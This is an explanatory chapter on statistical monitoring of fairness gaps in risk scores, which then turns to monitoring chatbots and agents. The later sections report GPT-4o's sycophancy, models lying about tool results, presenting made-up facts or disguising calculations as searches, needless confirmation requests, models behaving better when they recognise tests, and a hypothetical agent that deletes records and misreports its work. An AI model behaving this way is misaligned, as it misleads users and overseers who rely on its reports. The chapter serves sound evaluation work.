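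*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explained the conflict with a formula that takes three steps to derive. The derivation starts with N people with a base rate of p.

1. The system flags sensitivity × p × N true cases.
2. For each true case it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV people without the condition. At a PPV of 67%, for example, there is one false alarm for every two correct ones.
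3. There are (1 − p) × N people without the condition. Dividing the number of false alarms by this gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

For group A of the invented sepsis alert, this is (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × 0.5 × 0.9, or 5%, which matches the table in the first section.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity, each of the last two terms is the same for both groups, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The only exceptions are a system that flags no true cases and one that never raises a false alarm.

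This happened with COMPAS, the risk score for US defendants that ProPublica investigated. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. An earlier version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) gives false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants, and sensitivities of 72% and 52%. Putting these figures into the formula gives PPVs of about 62% and 59%. ProPublica objected to the gap in false positive rates, while the score's maker defended it by citing the similar PPVs.

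If COMPAS's PPV and sensitivity had both been 60% in each group, its false positive rates would have been 42% and 26%, so about 16 points of the 22-point gap would have remained.

Flag rates conflict with error rates for a similar reason. If two groups have equal error rates, the difference between their flag rates is:

(sensitivity − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates)

If a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in two groups with base rates of 20% and 10%, the groups' flag rates must differ by 7 points. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) notes that when base rates differ, no two of equal flag rates, equal error rates and calibration can hold together.

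A similar result applies to scores before anyone sets a threshold. Scores can be perfectly calibrated and also have equal averages across groups for people with the same outcome only if the groups' base rates are equal or the predictions contain no error. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) derives this result from one equation linking unfairness, accuracy and base rates.

### What the theorem does not show

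The formula doesn't imply that narrowing one gap must always widen another. If a system works worse for group B because it lacks good data on that group, collecting better data could narrow both gaps.

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| PPV | 80% | 40% | 58% |

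All three gaps narrow, and nobody in group A is worse off. The developer has to accept a trade-off only after running out of improvements like this one.

The theorem also concerns exact equality, which few organisations need. If two groups have base rates of 40% and 30%, a system could have sensitivities of 72% and 70%, PPVs of 80% and 77%, and false positive rates of 12% and 9%, with no gap larger than 3 points. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted, in one-point steps, how many such combinations satisfy the formula. Allowing gaps of up to 10 points raised the count from 3,640 to 199,314. With gaps of up to 5 points allowed, there were still many combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

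Bell and colleagues then looked for such combinations in five real datasets. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, with base rates of 40% for rural pupils and 28% for urban ones, they could keep all three gaps small while selecting anywhere from 5% to 90% of pupils. For a German exam, with base rates of 27% and 9%, they found no selection that kept all three small. The researchers picked people using their known outcomes, so the successes prove that a fair selection exists, but not that a developer could train a model to find it.

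Base rates can also change in response to the system. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) constructs cases in which people decide whether to comply with a rule partly based on how it treats them. Error rates and PPV can then both be equal across groups, even when the groups face different costs. The result shows what is mathematically possible, but a benefits agency couldn't rely on claimants to behave this way.

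### Choosing the gap to watch

False positives usually matter most when a flag leads to punishment, and missed cases matter most when it leads to help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that when a doctor compares a score with a single threshold, calibration matters most, because the score would be unusable without it.

Chouldechova connects the choice to a specific harm. Imagine a court that gives flagged defendants a longer sentence than unflagged ones. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is:

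(longer sentence − shorter sentence) × (gap in false positive rates)

If defendants labelled high risk got twelve months and the rest got no sentence, the 22-point gap in false positive rates in Broward County would mean that Black defendants who don't reoffend serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who don't reoffend. Equalising PPV would leave much of this harm in place, so a court that cared about it would set its alarm on false positive rates. Amsterdam faced a similar choice of metric with its welfare fraud model.

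An organisation can monitor several gaps but set a strict alarm limit for only one. It should calculate in advance how large the other gaps will be if it meets that limit. Otherwise, someone may later discover an unavoidable gap and treat it as a fault.

### How much of a gap could be chance

Suppose a system's measured false positive rate is 10% in group A and 13% in group B. The *standard error*, which is the typical size of the random error in the measured gap, is:

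√[rate A × (1 − rate A) ÷ n(A) + rate B × (1 − rate B) ÷ n(B)]

Here n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of people without the condition in each group, since only they can be false positives.

| People without the condition, per group | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 points | 0.9 | −3.2 to 9.2 points |
| 2,000 | 1.0 points | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 points |

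With 200 people per group, the result is consistent with anything from no gap to one three times as large as measured. With 2,000 per group, the same result is unlikely to be due to chance. An organisation needs about 1,800 people without the condition in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points in a single test. Detecting a gap half that size takes roughly four times as many people.

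Gaps in sensitivity are usually harder to measure because sensitivity is calculated only from true cases. At Michigan's 4.1% base rate for sepsis, a hospital would need almost 49,000 encounters from each group to collect 2,000 sepsis cases per group. These formulas also assume that the hospital knows who had sepsis and who belongs to which group. Missing outcomes and inferred group membership add errors that the confidence interval doesn't include.

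### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Repeated checks cause false alarms in monitoring, as they do in a live trial, but monitoring has no planned end. If there is no gap between groups and an analyst tests each week's new data at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the expected number is 2.6.

Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each week's data separately, reduces the chance of a false alarm in the first year to about one in three. That chance keeps rising after the first year, and an analyst who never stops testing will eventually get a false alarm.

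Comparing more groups produces more false alarms. A hospital that compares five groups with a reference group on two measures runs 10 tests a week, or 520 a year, and should expect 26 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% significance level by 520, to about 0.01% per test. A gap would then have to be 3.9 standard errors wide to set off an alarm. The 3-point gap above would be too small, even with 2,000 people per group.

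*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) measured both problems on standard fairness datasets. Repeating an ordinary test on each new batch of data raised the false alarm rate far above its nominal level. In the few cases where repeated testing was the fastest way to catch an unfair model, it also gave false alarms about half the time or more. Halving the permitted error rate with every batch mostly fixed the false alarms but made detection slow.

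Sequential methods are designed for data that keep arriving. The next three methods accumulate evidence across decisions or time windows, so the analyst doesn't have to judge each week on its own.

### Adding up small excesses with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is an old method from factory quality control. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applies it to fairness gaps. The analyst chooses a limit for the gap, a small slack that absorbs noise, and an alarm level. After each window of data, the running total changes as follows:

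new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + measured gap − limit − slack)

The alarm goes off when the total passes the alarm level. Narla uses a limit of 0.10, a slack of 0.01 and an alarm level of 0.10. If the gap is 0.14, each window adds 0.03:

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Total | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 (alarm) |

A steady gap of 0.20 would set off the alarm in the second window, and a steady gap of 0.12 would set it off in the eleventh. A single bad window doesn't necessarily set it off. If the gap jumps to 0.18 and then falls to 0.05, the total rises to 0.07 and drops back to 0.01.

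CUSUM's false alarm rate depends on how noisy each window is, so it isn't guaranteed. Suppose the two groups' true false positive rates are 10% and 20%, which puts the gap exactly at the limit. If each window includes 280 people without the condition from each group, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm every 70 windows. With only 70 such people from each group, it gives about one every 11 windows, although the settings and the system are the same. An organisation should therefore run simulations with its own group sizes before it chooses an alarm level.

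Narla tested the monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset. In each, group-specific thresholds had already adjusted the model's flag-rate gap, and Narla simulated a gradual return towards the original gap. The monitor raised an alarm for nine models within two steps because the adjustment had never brought them under the limit. Another five met the limit at first, and the monitor raised an alarm for them seven or eight steps into the simulated shift. It raised no alarm for the remaining seven. Six of those stayed under the limit, and the other reached a gap of about 0.13, but the simulation ended before enough excess had built up to trigger an alarm.

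### Betting against fairness

Chugg and colleagues use a different approach, in which an imaginary sceptic bets that the system is unfair. To test for a gap in false positive rates, the analyst does the following:

1. Start the sceptic with a wealth of 1.
2. Choose a bet, λ, between −0.5 and 0.5, using only earlier results. Chugg and colleagues use a standard formula that starts at zero and increases the bet as evidence builds up in one direction.
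3. Take one person without the condition from each group. Let x(A) and x(B) be 1 if the system flagged that person and 0 if it didn't.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ × [x(B) − x(A)].
5. Raise the alarm if the wealth reaches 1 ÷ α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For 5%, this is 20. Otherwise, return to step 2.

With a bet of 0.2, wealth rises by 20% if the system flagged only the person from group B, and falls by 20% if it flagged only the person from group A. Otherwise it doesn't change. If the groups have equal false positive rates, the gain and the loss are equally likely, so the sceptic can't make money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of wealth *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can check after every pair and stop at any time without raising that chance.

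If the system is unfair, wealth tends to grow exponentially. With false positive rates of 10% and 20%, a sceptic who made the best possible bet from the start would typically reach 20 after about 150 pairs. With rates of 10% and 13%, it would take about 1,350. Real tests take longer because the formula has to learn how much to bet. In general, the expected wait is roughly proportional to:

(1 ÷ gap²) × log[1 ÷ (gap² × α)]

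Few organisations need to know whether a gap is exactly zero. To test whether it exceeds a limit ε, the sceptic splits the money between two games, one for each direction of unfairness. In the first, the multiplier is 1 + λ × [x(B) − x(A) − ε], and in the second, A and B swap places. The alarm goes off when the wealth in either game, again starting from 1, reaches 2 ÷ α, or 40 at the 5% level. The bet λ must not be negative, because negative bets would make money whenever the gap was safely inside the limit. The range printed in the paper nevertheless includes negative values. The wait now depends on how far the gap is above ε, so a gap just over the limit can take a very long time to confirm.

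Monitoring more groups delays alarms only moderately. With ten comparisons, the Bonferroni correction raises the alarm level from 20 to 200, but because wealth grows exponentially, reaching 200 takes about 1.8 times as long as reaching 20.

The method also works on data collected for another purpose, if the organisation knows each person's chance of selection. It uses those chances to weight people, much as the random audits described earlier do, but uneven sampling slows detection.

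Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit, census and health insurance data. In one experiment, they ran a fair model for 400 steps and then replaced it with an unfair one. The betting test stayed within its permitted false alarm rate and usually detected unfairness sooner than the corrected version of the ordinary test. It is guaranteed to eventually detect a gap that persists, but it may miss one that closes after, for example, a month.

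### Monitors that report a range

A *runtime monitor* is software that runs alongside a system and updates its result after each decision the system makes. In recent research on fairness, the result is often an interval that should contain the true gap between groups. An organisation can raise an alarm when the whole interval is above its limit, and treat the system as compliant when the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the limit, the organisation needs more data.

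Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish two guarantees for such a monitor. A *pointwise sound* monitor has a small chance of error at each moment. If it runs forever, it will almost surely be wrong at some point, just as a test repeated every week eventually gives a false alarm. A *uniformly sound* monitor has a small chance of ever being wrong.

The second promise requires wider intervals. In a simple version for two groups, each with n people so far and a fixed false positive rate, the intervals are:

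pointwise: measured gap ± 2 × √[ln(4 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n]

uniform: measured gap ± 2 × √[ln(4n(n + 1) ÷ δ) ÷ 2n]

Here δ is the permitted chance of error. With n = 2,000 and δ = 5%, the pointwise interval is ±6.6 points and the uniform one is ±14 points. Both are wider than the ordinary interval of ±2 points in the table above, partly because these formulas allow for rates near 50%, where random variation is greatest. More refined methods give narrower intervals.

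Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, use refined methods of this kind for systems whose decisions may depend on earlier events. They assume that the process is a Markov chain, so the chance of the next event depends only on the current state. If the monitor observes only part of that state, they also assume that the process has already settled into its long-run pattern and that the analyst knows a limit on how slowly the influence of past states fades. A bank might find this last assumption hard to justify. In simulated lending and college admissions, the monitors updated in less than a millisecond per observation.

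Predicting a system's long-run behavior requires some assumption about the future. Cano and colleagues show that a monitor can always use a running average to report how a system has behaved so far, but can't predict the long-run result if the system might change in any way at any time. For example, a system that has treated two groups equally for a million decisions could stop doing so at the next one.

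### Comparing delays, false alarms and assumptions

The CUSUM example, where the gap is 0.14 and the limit is 0.10, can serve as a common test. The figures below assume that the two groups have false positive rates of 10% and 24%, and that each CUSUM window includes 280 people without the condition from each group.

| | CUSUM | Betting test | Uniformly sound monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed per group | About 1,100 | About 1,250 with the best bet | About 31,000 with the simple formula |
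| False alarms | About one every 70 windows if the gap is exactly at the limit | At most a 5% chance, ever | At most a 5% chance, ever |
| Main assumption | Noise in each window is similar to what the analyst planned for | The analyst fixes each bet before seeing the result | Fixed rates, or a process with a known structure |
| Published tests | Simulated shifts | Benchmark data, including a staged change of model | Simulated lending and admissions |

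CUSUM and the betting test take about the same time here, but CUSUM would eventually raise a false alarm if the gap stayed at the limit for years. That may be acceptable if investigating an alarm takes an analyst one afternoon. A regulator that intends to fine a company has more reason to want the betting test's guarantee. The monitor is the slowest in this simple form, but it also shows how large the gap might be, which the other two methods don't.

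A gap that is only slightly over its limit is hard for any method to detect. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested another sequential method on models that predict income, comparing men and women with a limit of 0.05. A flag-rate gap of 0.17 took about 200 queries to detect. A gap of 0.09 took about 2,350, and a quarter of those audits ended without a conclusion. For sensitivity gaps of about 0.08, between 70% and 80% of audits were inconclusive. A single test using all the available data reached the right answer on those sensitivity gaps every time, so stopping early makes small gaps harder to detect. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also do not claim that their method keeps to its nominal error rates.

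In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) came closer to real use by replaying the COMPAS records in date order. Their monitor matched each risk score with any later offence within a set period, and warned of unfairness early in the data, though a replay can't show whether a court would have acted on the warning. In simulated hiring and university decisions, where they knew which systems were fair, the monitor raised few enough false alarms to be useful. None of these studies monitored a live system, so their delays and false alarm rates are best treated as estimates to check locally.

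### Fairness drift in veterans' hospitals

The best evidence that fairness gaps change over time comes from *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals from 2013 to 2023. The researchers used the 2013 cases to build three models to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men. The models imitated a well-known surgical risk calculator and did not use race as an input. No doctor used their predictions, so the results are free of the feedback effects described earlier.

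The researchers ran two versions of each model, one left unchanged and one updated when a drift detector showed that calibration across all patients had worsened. The detector triggered two recalibrations of the death model, six of the readmission model and four of the pneumonia model.

The models had some gaps between groups at the start. The pneumonia model was 9 points more accurate for women than for men, but its sensitivity was 18 points lower for women (95% confidence interval 1 to 34 points). Women had fewer complications, and a model can be accurate for a low-risk group even if it misses many of that group's cases. An alarm based on accuracy would have flagged men as the disadvantaged group.

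Over the following decade, the unchanged models became less accurate overall, and several of their gaps changed too. Updating them had mixed effects.

| Gap | Model left unchanged | Model updated |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved for both |
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned almost to its original size |
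| Death: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia: calibration error, women and men | Narrowed | Stayed stable, and so was larger in later years than without updates |

(According to the paper's discussion, updates helped somewhat with the fourth gap, but its statistical test showed no effect.) Other gaps hardly changed. Calibration by race was mostly stable in all three models, with or without updates.

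The last row shows why a gap alone can mislead. The gap narrowed in the unchanged model because calibration got worse for men while staying stable for women. Updating the model helped men more, probably because they made up 91% of the cases it learned from, so the gap was larger than it would have been without the update. A hospital that watched only this gap would have preferred the model that was getting worse. Plotting each group's figures next to the gap would have prevented this mistake.

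Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory, and they judged some trends by eye. They didn't correct for the number of comparisons but used a stricter significance level of 1%. A hundred unrelated tests at that level would produce about one false finding, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The study provides little evidence about smaller groups because, even with 1.7 million cases, it had too few patients of other races to analyse every quarter.

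The study also doesn't show how often fairness drift harms patients, since nobody acted on the predictions. But every update followed a decline in overall calibration, and some gaps between groups kept widening anyway, so an alarm on overall performance can't replace alarms for each group.

### Setting the limit, window, group size and owner

**The limit** should depend on how much harm the organisation is willing to tolerate. Many researchers use 0.10, but Narla describes this as a convention without legal force. The limit is easier to choose when the gap is expressed as a number of people. If a benefits agency assesses 20,000 honest claimants from group B each year, a 3-point gap in false positive rates means 600 more of them are wrongly flagged than if the rates were equal. The agency should also use Chouldechova's formula to check that the limit is achievable. If it plans to keep PPV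 and sensitivity equal across groups, and its base rates make a 5-point gap in false positive rates unavoidable, an alarm set at 3 points will stay on permanently.

**The window** has to be long enough to include enough people from the smallest group and for outcomes to arrive, but a longer window delays the alarm. If an agency sees 50 honest claimants from group B each week, it will take 40 weeks to reach 2,000. CUSUM can combine shorter windows, and the betting test doesn't need a window. In the veterans' study, the pneumonia model's accuracy rose and fell with the time of year, so a seasonal difference between winter and summer could look like drift.

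**The minimum group size** prevents a handful of people from setting off the alarm. Narla found that one model's error-rate gap on the COMPAS data was 1.000, the largest possible value, with only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant in the test data. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap to 0.296. Even 30 is low for a reliable estimate. If a system wrongly flags 3 of 30 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. For sensitivity, the minimum should apply to the number of true cases instead of the number of people. An organisation still has a duty to groups below the minimum. If pooling several years of data doesn't bring a group up to the minimum, someone can review its cases individually.

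**The owner** is one named person who receives the alarm, has the authority to restrict or pause the system, and must respond by a deadline. A shared inbox is a poor substitute because everyone who reads it may assume that someone else will act. The owner also needs a deputy, and should be alerted to missing data as well as large gaps. If group B's outcomes stop arriving, the monitor can't detect a gap, and the owner could easily take the lack of alarms to mean there isn't one.

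As an example of combining these choices, suppose the invented hospital sees 80 patients with sepsis from group A and 20 from group B each month.

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Measure | Sensitivity in group A minus sensitivity in group B |
| Limit | 10 points |
| Window | One month, counted once diagnoses are complete |
| Minimum size | 20 sepsis cases per group, with months combined if there are fewer |
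| Alarm rule | CUSUM with a slack of 5 points and an alarm level of 20 points |
| Owner | The chief nursing officer, who must respond within five working days |

With Narla's slack of 1 point and alarm level of 10 points, a gap that stayed exactly at the limit would set off a false alarm about every six months, because 20 cases give a noisy estimate. The hospital's wider settings reduce this to about one false alarm every three or four years. They would usually catch the original 40-point gap within two months, but would take four or five months to catch a 20-point gap. If the hospital finds that too slow, it can accept more false alarms or combine its data with those of other hospitals that use the same alert.

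## Monitoring chatbots and agents

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. An alarm like those in the previous section wouldn't have helped, because none of the measures OpenAI used to approve a model tracked sycophancy.

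### How the GPT-4o update reached users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the failure in unusual detail. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

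| Stage | What OpenAI measured | Result | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other signals | The model learned to earn approval | Users sometimes prefer agreement to a better answer |
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and usefulness | Generally good | No test covered sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Did not block the release | Sycophancy can harm ordinary users |
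| Expert testing | Testers' impressions | Some felt the model was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test |
| A/B test | Thumbs clicks, preferences between responses, usage | Users seemed to like the model | Liking a response isn't the same as benefiting from it |

The A/B test was a weak check on the training because both relied partly on the same clicks. A model trained to get thumbs-up will tend to do well in a trial that measures success partly by thumbs-up, whether or not it serves users better. The testers' impressions came from a different source, so they were the best evidence OpenAI had against the update. OpenAI followed the A/B test and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

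The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then watched usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night, staff tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

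OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its approval process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even small updates. These changes address the failures in the table, but OpenAI didn't say how much unease among testers would stop a release.

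### Grading a sample of conversations

A chatbot's conversations don't come with labels, because a request for career advice, for example, has many good answers. A sepsis prediction can be checked against whether the patient develops sepsis. Commey (2026) describes other difficulties in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*: a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, what counts as a good answer depends on the user's purpose, and providers sometimes change a model without giving it a new version number.

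Changing a chatbot's instructions can matter as much as changing the model. Commey tested two small models on tasks that included answering questions from supplied documents with citations. On that task, adding generic rules to the user's message cut one model's passes from 26 of 30 cases to 9. Stricter instructions about output format, however, helped both models extract data. Thirty cases are too few to estimate either model's reliability, but the drop is large enough to show why a company should repeat its tests after editing a prompt.

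Ordinary software can check some properties, such as whether an answer includes a citation. For properties that require judgment, companies increasingly use a *model grader*, a language model that reads a conversation and answers a question about it. Commey estimates that grading 1,000 responses costs $10 to $50 with a model and over $1,000 with people, and that model grades typically have a correlation of 0.70 to 0.85 with human ones. Monitoring with a grader works roughly like this:

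1. Draw a random sample of conversations and remove identifying details. If a sample of 3,000 contains no case of some behaviour, the behaviour probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.
2. Give the grader a narrow question. "Did the assistant endorse a claim it had reason to think false?" is easier to answer consistently than "Was this a good response?"
3. Have people answer the same question for some of the conversations, without seeing the grader's answers. Include conversations that the grader flagged and ones it didn't.
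4. Calculate the grader's sensitivity and false positive rate from the human answers, and use them to correct the share of conversations flagged.
5. Repeat the human check whenever the chatbot, the grader or the mix of users changes.

The corrected rate can then feed an alarm such as CUSUM.

### How a small error rate swamps a rare behaviour

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how grader errors distort a measured rate. A grader flags some true cases and some conversations that are fine, so:

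flagged share = (sensitivity × true rate) + [false positive rate × (1 − true rate)]

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This correction works well for common behaviours. If 20% of a chatbot's answers omit something important, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% will flag 26% of answers. The correction then gives (26 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 20%.

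Now suppose the behaviour is rare, such as encouraging a user's delusion in 10 of 100,000 conversations, and the grader has the same sensitivity but a lower false positive rate of 1%.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |

More than 99% of the flags are wrong, and the flagged share is about 100 times the true rate. If the behaviour became twice as common, flags would rise only from 1,009 to 1,018, an increase that would be easy to miss.

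The correction can't make this measurement reliable, because it depends on knowing the false positive rate almost exactly. If human reviewers estimated that rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected figure would be 122 per 100,000 instead of 10. If they estimated it at 1.1%, the corrected figure would be negative.

For half of the flags to be correct, the grader could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 acceptable conversations. To confirm that it was this accurate, people would have to read about 33,000 acceptable conversations without finding one false alarm. Using the grader as a filter and having people read the 1,009 flagged conversations takes much less work. They would find the nine true cases among them, but would still need to test the grader on known examples to estimate how many it misses.

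A similar problem affects *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. In June 2026, the institute asked six chatbots leading questions based on false or misleading claims about US elections. According to a model grader, no chatbot affirmed the claims more than 4% of the time in English. Analysts checked 5% of the grades, about 30 answers, and put the grader's accuracy between 92% and 100%. The grader is accurate enough to show that the chatbots usually reject such claims, but an error rate of up to 8% is too high to establish whether a chatbot affirms 4% of them or almost none.

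Comparing two chatbots adds another risk, because a grader may judge one's answers more accurately than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a grader's quality as J, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On a set of biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates ranked the less accurate model higher, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before relying on the same correction for both.

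### Forecasting behaviour by replaying conversations

Grading live conversations finds a problem only after users have encountered it. In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to estimate a new model's behaviour before release, which it calls *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes five steps.

1. **Sample.** Choose random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
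2. **Regenerate.** Have the new model write the next response.
3. **Audit.** Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. **Forecast.** Fix a grader's instructions for each known behaviour. The share of responses it flags is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

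The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all GPT-5-series models that reason before answering. Of the 20 behaviours they tracked, eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly kinds of deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The data came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those.

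For the most recent model, GPT-5.4, the team registered one set of forecasts before release. It then improved the simulation and registered a final set after release, on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results from real conversations. Tests on the three earlier models were retrospective.

The method simulates only one response at a time, so it can't show how a user and a flattering chatbot might encourage each other over a long conversation. It also depends on someone choosing what to measure. The 20 behaviours include reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional dependence, but not flattery in general. Replaying conversations might have exposed the GPT-4o problem in 2025, but only if the audit had detected it or someone had written a grader for it.

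### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The simulation did best at predicting whether rates of disallowed content would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's older test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the older test in 7 (54%).

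Three of the older test's six misses involved extremist content. None of the models had given an extremist response to its prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. When small changes are also counted, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16. The 92% figure comes from a favourable subset, the cases with larger changes, and a developer can't know before release which behaviours will fall into it.

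The simulation was no more accurate overall than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses.

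| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of simulated responses would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the behaviour would become much less common, but it became three times as common, and its actual rate was 21 times the predicted rate. A safety team relying on that prediction might have stopped monitoring a problem that was getting worse.

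To find the cause of errors like this, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The rates should have matched real use, but some didn't, because the simulation ran the model differently from the live product. Without that difference, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what the team suspects was the main cause, but only new forecasts would show how much this helps.

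OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses might be 15 or about 7. But the forecasts and the real rates came from the same graders, so they would agree even if the graders made the same mistakes both times. For example, the measured rate of extremist content with GPT-5.4 was 4.6 per 100,000, and a false positive rate of 2 per 100,000 would account for nearly half of that.

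OpenAI also warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers still need tests that try to provoke rare and severe failures.

Models can often recognise those deliberate tests and may behave better as a result. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A good result on a recognisable test is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use than a good result on replayed conversations.

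### Agents that act through tools

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools to search, edit files or send messages. Its final message may not accurately describe what it did. Suppose an agent deletes 300 customer records it couldn't match, then reports that it has tidied the database. A grader that read only the report might approve it, but the deletions would appear in the log. Commey recommends evaluating the whole sequence of steps, measuring the success rate of each tool, and reviewing irreversible actions.

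Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the files and websites it used have changed since, and giving an unreleased agent real tools could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent, Codex. They gave this model the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services.

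They then showed a separate model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without this extra material, the model mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the model did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. Replaying GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4 also gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one company's programmers, and agents that handle payments or patient records may be harder to simulate.

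### A public version for outside researchers

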